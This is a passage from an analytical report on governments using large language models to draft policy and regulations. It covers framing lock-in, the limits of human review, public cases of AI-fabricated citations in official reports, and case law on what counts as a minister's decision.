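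Reversing a rule does not always undo its effects. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) points out that even if a court finds that an agency followed an unlawful process, firms may already have benefited from later compliance deadlines. Other firms may have put off projects because they didn't know which rules would apply.

The doctrine makes the US Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini more consequential. Officials can revise a machine-written proposal freely before publication, but afterwards its scope limits what they can put in the final rule without starting again. If they accept a narrow proposal because they expect to improve it later, they may be able to improve only the details.

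### AI drafts as sources for later drafts

AI could make a framing harder or easier to change, but the case for either effect rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. Ascher and the Institute for Government, who make several of the arguments, did not test whether teams using AI change course more or less often. The co-writing experiments measured people's opinions straight after they wrote, and did not follow a team over several months. A government could test the effect directly by giving 20 teams the same policy question, ten with AI and ten without. After a month, it could give every team strong evidence for a different framing and count how many in each group switch.

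The risk is clearest when officials reuse AI drafts as source documents. Suppose a team's shared folder contains 12 papers, six on sales to children and six on caffeine content. An official uses an AI tool to write six notes about the age limit and saves them in the folder. Now 12 of the 18 documents are about sales to children, although nobody has done new research. If all six notes quote the same study from the folder, a reader could find its result in seven documents and mistake the repetition for agreement between separate studies.

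If the tool picked a document at random each time and the official saved a note with that document's framing, the folder would work like the Pólya urn. In practice the effect could be stronger, because retrieval-augmented generation favours passages close in meaning to the request. A question about the age limit will tend to retrieve notes about the age limit, which may use almost the same words as the question. A paper on caffeine content could fall below the cut-off and never reach the model.

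Officials reused old briefs long before LLMs, and a new official often starts with whatever the last one wrote. AI gives them more to reuse, since a team can now produce more notes in an afternoon than it used to write in a month. Labelling those notes and keeping them in a separate folder that the AI tool doesn't search would prevent much of the problem.

Early framing can also persist within one conversation. Ascher describes "contextual drift", in which a model gradually treats a user's premises as established background. If an official begins by mentioning the planned age limit, the model's answers may still be based on that limit 20 questions later, when the official asks how to reduce the harm from energy drinks. Starting a new conversation removes the premise unless the official types the same opening sentence again.

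### Less time for dissent

Colleagues often notice a bad framing by chance. Someone hears about the project over lunch, or a specialist returns from leave and reads the draft. Suppose five colleagues each have a 3% chance per week of noticing that the ministry has ignored caffeine content. Over 12 weeks, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them notices (1 − 0.97^60). If AI helps the ministry finish in two weeks, the chance falls to 26% (1 − 0.97^10).

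The ministry would lose this protection even if every AI draft were as good as a human one, because the process is shorter. It could instead finish the draft in two weeks and leave the other ten for challenge, if the minister's deadline allows. The American transport department's 30-day target leaves little time for this. Ascher recommends that agencies limit their use of LLMs to what staff can properly review.

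Extra time helps only if people feel able to object. Senior officials who have already praised the age limit may ignore a colleague's warning in week 11 as easily as in week 2.

### Junior staff and lost expertise

Officials need to know a subject to notice what a framing leaves out. The Institute for Government describes a paradox in which LLMs make subject expertise more important while taking over the tasks through which junior officials have usually acquired it. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

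This argument is plausible, but the effect would take years to appear, so a short trial would miss it. The three-month patent-drafting experiment found no gain in junior lawyers' reviewing skill, but that doesn't show they lost any.

A department's use of AI could also become hard to reverse, much like the framing of a single policy. If the department stops training people to review evidence by hand, it will eventually have few people who can teach the skill. Going back would then become harder each year, even if the department decided that its AI reviews were too narrow.

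The Institute for Government suggests two ways to prevent this. Departments could reserve some basic research tasks for junior officials, which would be less efficient but easy to introduce. They could also change how people learn, by having senior officials train juniors as law firms train apprentices, or by sending future policy officials to work in frontline services first. The Institute suggests starting with reserved tasks while testing the more ambitious ideas. Frontline work could help with framing because an official might learn something that isn't in any document the model can search. For example, an official who spent a few months with school nurses might learn that pupils are getting the drinks from their parents, in which case neither shop checks nor an age limit would have much effect.

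### Cheap alternative drafts

AI can also make it easier to abandon a framing. Ascher suggests using LLMs to play devil's advocate, explain competing views and make the strongest case for alternatives to a proposal. An official could ask for one brief that treats energy drinks as a problem of sales, another as a problem of caffeine content and a third as a problem of advertising. Before LLMs, few teams could spare the time to write two briefs they expected to discard.

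Asking the same question several times can also help, and Ascher recommends it as a way to expose uncertainty in an answer. If ten new conversations produce six answers about shops and four about caffeine content, the official knows the first answer was partly chance. Ten answers about shops would be weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from one model.

Faster drafting also reduces the delay caused by switching policies. In the earlier example, finishing the age limit would take another 20 days and preparing a caffeine cap would take 90, so switching would add 70 days. If AI halves both times, switching would add only 35 days, so the ministry should switch in some cases where it would previously have been right to carry on.

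But AI mostly saves time on reading and drafting, which make up most of the work of switching before a proposal is public. It can't shorten the weeks people need to answer a second consultation, recover what shops have spent on age-checking equipment, or prevent the minister's embarrassment in an interview. It therefore helps mainly at the stage when switching is already easiest. An official who asks for the caffeine brief before the minister approves the terms of reference can present both approaches as real choices. After the announcement, the brief would take no longer to produce, but the minister would have much less reason to read it.

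## Human review and other safeguards

Governments usually respond to worries about AI-drafted advice by saying that a person checks it. The Redbox records and most of the Irish departments' rules rely on this check. But it can fail, and experienced people have missed false AI-generated material in several well-documented cases.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an AI-drafted brief on energy drinks says that 40% of 14-year-olds drink one every day, but the study it cites found 4%. To correct the figure, an official needs enough knowledge of the subject to find 40% suspicious, time and access to the study to check it, and the authority to delay the brief while the minister's office is waiting for it.

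*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a more general list of what people overseeing an AI system need in order to prevent harm reliably. They must be able to change what happens ("causal power"), know what is wrong and how to fix it ("epistemic access"), be in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) mentions tiredness and drunkenness as ways to lose that control, and adds that reviewers have to stay motivated. Staying motivated can be hard, since an official who has checked 50 accurate summaries may only skim the 51st.

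In a ministry, these conditions are often split between several people. A junior official has the sources, a specialist in another team has the expertise, and a senior official has the authority. Each may assume that somebody else has checked the 40% figure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight is first a problem of organisational design and only then one of interface design. A warning on the screen is little help to an official who has 30 briefs to clear by Friday.

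### Errors that remain after review

Even a good reviewer misses some errors. If a brief contains 200 factual claims, each with a 3% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, about two errors would remain on average.

- expected errors in the draft = 200 × 0.03 = 6
- expected errors after review = 6 × 0.3 = 1.8
- chance of at least one error after review = 1 − (1 − 0.03 × 0.3)^200 = 84%

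The calculation in the last line uses a 0.9% chance that each claim is both wrong and missed. It assumes that errors are independent, although in practice they may cluster.

A draft written by a person needs the same arithmetic.

| Claims wrong in the draft | Errors the reviewer catches | Expected errors left | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 70% | 1.8 | 84% |
| 3% | 90% | 0.6 | 45% |
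| 1% | 70% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.2 | 18% |

An error in an AI-assisted brief doesn't show that a human draft would have been better. To compare the two, a department would need to know how often each kind of draft contains errors and how often reviewers catch them, and no department seems to have published this data for policy briefs. The catch rates could well differ, because a reviewer may know which colleague is careless with figures, while an LLM's mistakes can turn up anywhere and tend to sound plausible.

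Thorough checking is also slow. Checking 200 claims at five minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, which could easily be more time than the AI saved on drafting.

The calculation counts only false claims. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that an LLM's text can mislead by omitting or overemphasising evidence, even if every part of it is correct. A reviewer could confirm all 200 claims and still approve a brief that leaves out the strongest study against an age limit.

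### Invented references in public reports

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review an IT system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the department published it. In August, a welfare academic told a journalist that the report cited two works by Lisa Burton Crawford that don't exist, one of them on five different pages. These details come from letters the department released. SightsIn Plus, a trade website, names the academic as Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney. The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025).

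The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used it to complete citations and summarise a court case, and accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that nobody at Deloitte had told it AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte corrected the report in September but said that the findings and recommendations hadn't changed. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that it published a further corrected version in February 2026.

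Deloitte may be right that its findings didn't depend on the false references, since much of the work involved comparing the IT system with the rules it was meant to apply. But in that case the references misled readers about how much legal scholarship supported the report.

In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a ten-year education plan led by co-chairs Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough. It contained at least 15 citations to articles and documents that don't exist, according to a CBC story quoted in *Newfoundland’s 10-year Education Action Plan Cites Sources That Don’t Exist* (Price, 2025). It cited a film that was never made. Radio-Canada reported the false citations in September. The education department later blamed AI, hinted that the errors had arisen inside government, and promised an updated report, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I.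 errors in Education Accord originated within government*. It is unclear whether any recommendation changed.

The province had the same problem with a 526-page health staffing plan by Deloitte. According to Fortune (2025), the plan based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on invented papers. CTV News reported that one of them supposedly examined the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers within the province instead of overseas. An invented paper like this could do more harm than a false reference in the background section, because a minister might use the comparison to decide where to recruit.

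In 2025, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø proposed closing schools and nurseries, relying on a report with false references. One cited a non-existent book by a real professor, Thomas Nordahl, according to the AI Incident Database. The local newspaper iTromsø says it was the first to reveal that ChatGPT had made up references in the report (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026, in *Skolen min*). The municipality's chief executive admitted that staff had used AI, the director responsible for education left her post, and the municipality halted the consultation, according to Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*.

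The consultancy PwC reviewed the case and found no grounds for saying that the invented sources had affected the proposal's conclusion. If PwC is right, the AI output made no difference under the causal test, because the council had already decided four years earlier, in 2021, that it wanted fewer, larger schools. The errors still delayed the policy. In April 2026 the municipality was inviting bids for a new evidence study, according to Tromsø kommune's *Knowledge basis nursery and school structure Tromsø municipality* (2026).

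In each of these cases, outsiders exposed the errors after publication. We can't infer from this how often review fails, because an invented reference that an official catches never reaches the news. But these errors would have been quick to find. If it takes two minutes to search for a title, one person could check 300 references in ten hours. The education plan cost more than $755,000, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*, so the province could have afforded the check.

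### The West Midlands Police report

In October 2025, West Midlands Police recommended to Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv be barred from a match against Aston Villa in the city. The chief inspector of constabulary later listed eight inaccuracies in a report that the police gave the group on 24 October (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*). One was a reference to a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. An interviewee told inspectors that the reference came from a Microsoft Copilot search.

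At least one of the other errors had a human cause. The report said 5,000 officers had policed Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 when talking about a match in Paris.

Several people could have stopped the report. A senior commander wrote it, and Cooke found that it appeared to have approval from the top of the force. But the commander in charge of intelligence wasn't involved, and some of the material never went through the force's intelligence unit. The advisory group could also have questioned it, since the events in Amsterdam were on public record. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) criticised the group for not challenging the police enough.

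The false match can't have caused the ban, because the group advised it on 16 October, eight days before the report. But the committee found that Copilot had also produced some of the claims about disorder in Amsterdam, and that the police had included AI-derived information in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October. The police didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but Cooke notes that the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban. The police also had genuine intelligence about threats of disorder in Birmingham. So AI may have strengthened the case for the ban, which stayed in place for the match, but we can't tell whether the group would have decided differently without AI.

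The Sunday Times questioned the police's account of Amsterdam in November. In December, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the false match came from "social media scraping". In January he said it came from a Google search and that the force didn't use AI. He corrected this in writing six days later. The committee concluded that he hadn't intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot, which the officers had used without authorisation. He has since left the job, and the police complaints body is investigating him for gross misconduct, along with three other officers, according to Jewish News' *Ex-police chief and three other officers under investigation*.

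Cooke's main explanation was confirmation bias. The police expected trouble from Maccabi fans, so they overstated the evidence for it. The senior officers had plenty of expertise and authority, but little reason to question a claim that fitted what they already believed.

### The asylum interview summaries

A British pilot provides rare evidence about officials who work from AI summaries, although they were deciding asylum claims rather than making policy. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Between May and October 2024, officials with the summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript than a comparison group. Specialists had first checked every summary and withdrawn the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete.

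The saving is hard to interpret because it covers only the officials' time. If a specialist needed 25 minutes to check each summary against the transcript, the tool would have increased the total time spent. The pilot also found similar decision quality in both groups, but the officials never saw the faulty 9% of summaries, so we can't infer that decisions would be as good without the specialists. In 1,000 cases, about 90 summaries would be faulty, and if officials noticed 70% of those, they would miss about 27.

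The Home Office reports that 23% of users weren't fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered the survey, so that is about six people. The summaries also didn't show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some officials said this meant they saved little time.

An AI summary can influence a decision without replacing any stage of the process. If it leaves out an applicant's arrest, an official who uses it to refresh their memory may give the arrest less weight. But none of the officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, or could, since the tool didn't replace any stage.

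Critics have raised further problems:

- Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information.
- Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that nobody outside knows whether the errors were more common for some nationalities, languages or complex cases.
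- A legal opinion described by EIN, an immigration law website, says that applicants don't see the tools' output and apparently aren't told that officials use AI.

The second objection matters because the rate could be much higher than the 9% average for some interviews, such as those conducted through an interpreter. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality but accepts that the pilot was too small to test every group.

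In April 2026, an MP asked how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers. Norris (2026) replied in *Asylum* that the summary tool follows the "human in the loop" principle and that officials can't use it to decide a claim. Another written answer, the Home Office's *Asylum*, says that the department hasn't yet introduced the tool in normal casework. All asylum decision-makers can already use a separate tool that searches country policy information, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*.

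### Green's critique of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that answers like the minister's can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some say officials must be free to override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human oversight. Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

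His evidence includes people wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an algorithm's output. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants, which increased detention. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias can persist after training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites similar evidence from medicine, a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

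Green also argues that ineffective oversight makes a bad tool look acceptable. An agency adopts the tool because a person will check it, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person instead of the leaders who chose the tool.

Green gives the example of a case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider risk scores when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use scores that can only support sentences judges would have chosen anyway, and that scores meant to improve sentencing have to influence it. AI-drafted briefs raise the same difficulty, because a department can't consistently claim that a tool improves its decisions and also that it has no influence on them.

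One possible reply is that oversight fails when the conditions it needs are missing, and that agencies could supply them. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare algorithm in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) studied AI-assisted social science research with structured human checkpoints. The checkpoints led people to find many weaknesses earlier or stop the work, and they helped most with an unfamiliar historical dataset. But a substantial share of the studies still failed the hardest criterion, which was credibly identifying cause and effect.

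Another reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss trial. A judge can't look these up the way an official can look up whether a book exists, so Green's evidence may be too pessimistic about catching invented references. Relins and Birks would probably answer that LLMs make other errors harder to catch. Developers can measure how often a facial recognition system is wrong, but there is no agreed standard for a correct policy analysis. Both points seem right to me, but about different errors. Review should work fairly well for false references and much less well for missing evidence.

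The evidence on who gets blamed is mixed. Senior people faced consequences in Tromsø, where a director left her post, and in the West Midlands, where the former chief constable is under investigation. But both cases had become public scandals, and smaller errors may be easier to blame on whoever used the tool.

Green would keep human review, but he proposes that an agency first publish evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned human review works. The agency could then use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would fit the asylum tool well, but it is harder to apply to a general chatbot because, as Relins and Birks note, each new use takes only a prompt. A department can't hold a public review every time an official types a question. It could hold one for regular uses, such as summarising consultation responses, but this wouldn't have stopped officers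 from using Copilot without permission.

### Other safeguards

Departments can add other safeguards, each of which addresses a different failure.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer forms a view before seeing the AI output | Anchoring on the model's answer | Errors that fit the reviewer's own view |
| A second brief from a different starting point | Missing evidence and options | Gaps that both briefs share |
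| Links from claims to passages | False or unsupported claims | Omissions, and errors in the source |
| Kept prompts and drafts | Disputes about where a claim came from | The original error |
| Public registers of AI tools | Undisclosed tools | Unauthorised use, and errors in a particular brief |

Forming a view first may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people working with an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, right. It concludes that it is difficult to help people in this position meaningfully. The West Midlands case also suggests a risk, since the police already had a view and accepted false claims that supported it. An official could reduce this risk by also writing down what evidence would change their mind. There seems to be no published test of either step with policy briefs.

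The second brief also appears to be untested. It would probably help most with a problem such as the missing caffeine cap, which a reviewer could miss even after a week of checking facts. It would work best if the two briefs used different sources and, ideally, different models.

Links from claims to source passages have the clearest practical benefit. If a link cuts the time to check a claim from five minutes to one, an official can check 200 claims in just over three hours instead of nearly 17. But the links help only if officials open them. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox* record says that users were given citations and told to verify every output, but the record has no figures on how often they did so. It describes the training as "fairly minimal", mainly a guide, regular webinars and help from the product team. The FDA report proposes that civil servants spend at least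 2.5% of their time on training, or about five and a half days in a 220-day working year. Training in how to check sources may help, though Green's evidence suggests that warnings about automation bias won't be enough.

Keeping prompts and drafts would have shortened the argument about the West Midlands errors, though it wouldn't have prevented them. Eighty days passed between the police report and the chief constable's admission that the match came from Copilot. An officer had also disposed of his handwritten notes of the key meeting with the Dutch police, so inspectors couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch had said. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes similar concerns in the United States that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

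Outsiders can learn from public registers that a tool exists, though sometimes rather late. The Redbox entry appeared in October 2025, more than six months after the trial officially ended. Ministers also can't learn from an entry whether AI helped write a particular brief. A short note in the brief could state which parts an LLM drafted and who checked them. This would depend on staff being honest about their use of AI, and in the Deloitte case staff broke the firm's own policy on telling clients about it.

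Departments could also test their reviewers by putting ten known errors into a practice brief, including a missing study and an invented reference, and counting how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers found every error except the missing study, the department would know it needed a second brief more than another round of fact-checking.

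## What the law counts as making a decision

Judges have argued for most of a century about how much of a decision an official can leave to other people, though they don't refer to the formal, causal and reasons tests by name. Legislatures have more recently set rules on how much an official can leave to a machine. Nearly all the case law concerns summaries written by people, so it can only be applied to AI by analogy.

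### Deciding from someone else's summary

In 1933, the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order capping what market agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies claimed that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. An acting secretary had heard the oral argument but didn't make the order. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear," and the US Supreme Court allowed the agencies to try to prove their claim.

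Hughes allowed an examiner to take the evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary himself appraised the evidence that justified the order. The court also refused to treat the order's reference to "careful consideration" as proof that he had done so, because an agency could then meet its legal duty "by mere assertion". A line in a file stating that an official reviewed an AI draft is open to the same objection.

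An LLM could replace the subordinates who sift the evidence, but the department would have to show that the LLM was competent. A department can judge junior officials by their training and past work, and can ask them what they left out. To judge an LLM, the department would need test results on similar material, such as the share of relevant studies the LLM finds.

When the dispute returned to the US Supreme Court in 1938, the agencies' lawyers argued that subordinates must analyse the evidence as a whole and must not choose between conflicting readings of it. This was their argument, not the court's ruling. The standard would be hard for an LLM summary to meet, because a summary can present one reading without mentioning that another exists.

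*Morgan* is less useful to critics of AI-drafted policy than its famous sentence suggests. The statute in that case required a "full hearing", and Hughes called the Secretary's duty "widely different from ordinary executive action". An agency that sets an age limit for energy drinks by publishing a proposal and inviting comments usually isn't holding that kind of hearing. It's also hard to prove that an official didn't consider the evidence. When the stockyards dispute reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time, in 1941, the court held that the Secretary should never have had to testify about how he had studied the record. So American courts recognise something like the reasons test but rarely let anyone question officials about their reasoning.

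### What a minister has to know

English law starts close to the formal test. In the wartime *Carltona* case, factory owners challenged a requisition because an official, not the minister, had ordered it. The court held that the official's act was legally the minister's own rather than a delegated one, according to the case digest *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*. That principle concerns civil servants. Parliament legislated separately for computers in the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. Parliament would have had less need for that provision if a computer's output already counted as the minister's act.

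When ministers decide personally, courts may look at what they knew. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), a mining company had told the Australian government that an official report understated how much granting land to Aboriginal claimants would harm the company. The minister approved the grant without knowing about the company's claim. The High Court of Australia accepted that ministers can't read every paper and may rely on "a summary of the relevant facts". But if the summary leaves out an important fact that the law requires the minister to consider, the minister hasn't considered it, and a court can set the decision aside.

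The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2005, when health shops challenged a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy for anxiety. The government argued that the law treats ministers as knowing whatever their officials know. The court rejected this argument, according to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *National Association of Health Stores v. Department of Health*. It held that ministers needn't know every detail but must know enough to take account of everything legally relevant. The court upheld the ban. The minister who signed the medicines order knew that a leading expert opposed it and had seen a summary of his objections.

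By this reasoning, if an LLM omits a fact that the minister must consider, the decision is as vulnerable as if an official had omitted it. In the kava-kava case, officials knew about the expert's research, and the argument was about whether their knowledge counted as the minister's. But when a tool sorts 2,000 consultation responses, an objection can be in the department's files without anybody there knowing about it. If an official's knowledge doesn't count as the minister's, the contents of a database can hardly count either.

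Many omissions are lawful, because a court can set a decision aside for an omission only if the law required the minister to consider what was left out. Where the statute doesn't list what to consider, the court has to infer it from the statute's subject, scope and purpose. A judge might think a sensible minister would want to know that manufacturers could avoid an age limit by selling smaller cans, but still find that the law didn't require the minister to consider it.

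The causal test often matters at the end of a case, because English courts must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. So a claimant who proves that an AI summary left out a vital study may still lose if the minister had promised the age limit at an election.

### The Net Zero Strategy case

The closest case to an AI-drafted policy brief is probably the High Court's *Friends of the Earth Limited v Secretary of State for Business* (2022), which involved a general policy rather than a decision about one person or company. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the Secretary of State to prepare policies that will enable Britain to meet its carbon budgets, which are five-year legal limits on emissions. Officials calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver 95% of the cuts needed for the 2033–2037 budget.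 The minister approved the strategy on the basis that other effects would make up the remaining 5%.

The High Court objected to gaps in the minister's brief, not to the 95% figure. The department had calculated what each policy would contribute, but the brief gave only the combined effect. It also didn't explain which policies would make up the shortfall, or how. Without this information, the court held, the minister couldn't decide for himself how much weight to give the figures or judge the risk of missing the target. The Act made the Secretary of State, not his officials, responsible for this judgement. The court found the approval unlawful and ordered a new report to Parliament.

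The breakdown mattered because a minister who sees only the total can't tell whether a strategy depends on one policy or spreads the risk across several. Suppose one policy supplies 50 of the 95 percentage points and nine others supply five each. The strategy would deliver 45% of the cuts if the large policy failed, but 90% if one of the small ones did.

An official could easily produce the same defect by asking an LLM to reduce a ten-row table to one sentence. But the ruling depended on the duties in the Climate Change Act. A ministry working on energy drinks, with no statutory target to meet, might lawfully give its minister only a total.

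Claimants also need to find out what the brief contained. In the kava-kava case, *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health*, the two sides agreed to rely on a description of the brief, but the court remarked that it "would have required the briefing to be produced". If a department has also kept its prompts and drafts, a court may be able to trace an omission to the model, the official's instructions or a later edit.

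### Whether a decision needs a mental process

The central question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, was whether the government had made a decision, which nobody doubted in the cases above.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1,157,000, of which about A$335,000 was interest. He asked the office to cancel the interest. An official entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated a letter that the official didn't read before it went out. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which included estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid. That left about A$318,000 of the original debt, and the tax office later refused to cancel most of the interest.

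Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel the interest needed both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of it. The official hadn't reached any conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The judges therefore found that nobody had decided to cancel it, even though the letter implied otherwise.

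Justice Kerr disagreed, writing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when automated systems do more of the work. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. Otherwise, he argued, agencies could disown their letters by pointing to what an official had been thinking. He also doubted the majority's expectation that such cases would be rare. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

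The majority's rule resembles the reasons test but is much easier to meet, because the decision-maker must reach a conclusion but needn't have a good reason for it. A minister who signs an AI-drafted brief after reading only the recommendation has still reached a conclusion, so the signature would probably count as a decision.

The rule also let the tax office go back on its promise, at the expense of the person who had relied on its letter. A stricter test of human thought therefore doesn't always protect the public better. Kerr's approach, which is closer to the formal test, would have held the tax office to what its system sent. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision". Legislatures can also settle the point. Kerr cited an Australian law on business names that already treats a computer's decision as the agency's.

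### The Gunning principles

English courts judge most public consultations by four principles from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*:

- The public body consults while its proposal is still at a formative stage.
- It gives enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond.
- It allows enough time for both.
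- It conscientiously takes the responses into account before it decides.

The second principle could matter if a proposal relies on an AI forecast. The Consultation Institute's *What must consultation papers disclose* says public bodies struggle to decide how much to publish, because they attract complaints for giving too much information and lose court cases for giving too little. In 2008, the Court of Appeal considered a challenge by the drug company Eisai to NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund. NICE had given Eisai only a read-only copy of its economic model of dementia drugs, and the court held that fairness required a version the company could run itself. *A model consultation?* (Dedman and Brasted, 2009) discusses this ruling alongside a later one on balancing disclosure against confidentiality.

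If the health ministry proposes an age limit because an LLM predicted a 20% fall in sales, a drinks manufacturer could argue that it needs the prompt and the name of the model to test the prediction. Even with both, the manufacturer might get a different answer or find that the developer has withdrawn that version. The ministry could reduce this problem by running the forecast many times and publishing all the results.

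Ministers can usually keep advice from their own officials confidential during a consultation, but they can't always do so with outside advice. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health, Ex parte United States Tobacco* (1990), the government had agreed with a company to open an oral snuff factory in Britain, then decided to ban the product after taking advice from independent experts. The Divisional Court struck down the ban because ministers had refused to show the company that advice. An LLM's analysis doesn't clearly belong to either category. A department would probably call it part of an official's internal work, but a claimant could reply that a private company built the model and that the official can't explain its reasoning.

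The fourth principle resembles the reasons test because "conscientiously" describes how the decision-maker treats the responses. It doesn't obviously require an official to read all 2,000 responses, and ministers have long relied on summaries by staff or consultants. A claimant would probably do better to show that an important objection never reached the minister than to complain that software sorted the responses.

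### The American duty to answer comments

American agencies have to respond in writing to significant comments on a proposed rule. A comment is generally significant if it makes a relevant point that could require changing the rule, however few people make it.

The Supreme Court applied this duty in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), a case about a federal plan to reduce ozone pollution from 23 states. Some commenters had questioned whether the plan's requirements would still make sense if several states dropped out of it. By five votes to four, the court put the plan on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency probably hadn't given an adequate answer. Justice Barrett wrote in dissent that nobody had clearly raised this objection during the comment period. An agency can't safely treat a model's list of objections as complete when even Supreme Court justices disagree about whether a set of comments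 contains one.

An LLM could also draft a reply to every comment, which would make it easier to formally satisfy the duty. Commenters may get a better service than agencies offered before if an official reads each comment and its reply. Otherwise, the agency will publish thousands of reasons that nobody there has considered.

### Court review of AI-drafted rules

When American judges review an agency's rule, they usually ask whether the agency examined the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation for its choice. They judge the rule on the reasons the agency published when it issued the rule. Under this standard, a rule isn't unlawful merely because a model drafted it, but a court could strike it down if it relies on a fabricated study or if the agency left an objection unanswered.

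*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher's April 2026 essay, compares LLMs to law clerks and junior lawyers, a role much like that of the competent subordinates in *Morgan*. Ascher writes that both good policy and legal doctrine require people to validate anything a model contributes to a rule. His test is whether checking the output takes less work than doing the task without AI. An agency lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court case, but would struggle to check a claim that it is consistent with every case. Ascher also wants reviewers to see the prompts so they can tell whether a colleague led the model towards an answer.

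He doesn't claim that courts would enforce these principles, and he leaves open whether using LLMs is compatible with administrative law. The comparison with junior staff could help agencies, since courts have long accepted that senior officials sign work they didn't write. It could also hurt them, because an agency that uses a tool without proper checks, knowing it makes confident-sounding mistakes, can't easily describe it as competent.

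A challenger might argue that the published reasons aren't the agency's real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed "contrived". Suppose the file on an energy-drinks rule contains the prompt "Write a justification for an age limit of 16." A challenger could cite this as evidence that the agency chose the rule first and looked for reasons afterwards. But officials often ask lawyers for the same thing after forming their own view. The census ruling concerned an explanation that didn't match what officials had done, so a court would have to extend it to cover a rule that officials had no clear reasons for.

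### Statutes on automated decisions

Legislatures and governments have drawn their own lines, mostly to protect people from automated decisions about their loans, jobs or benefits.

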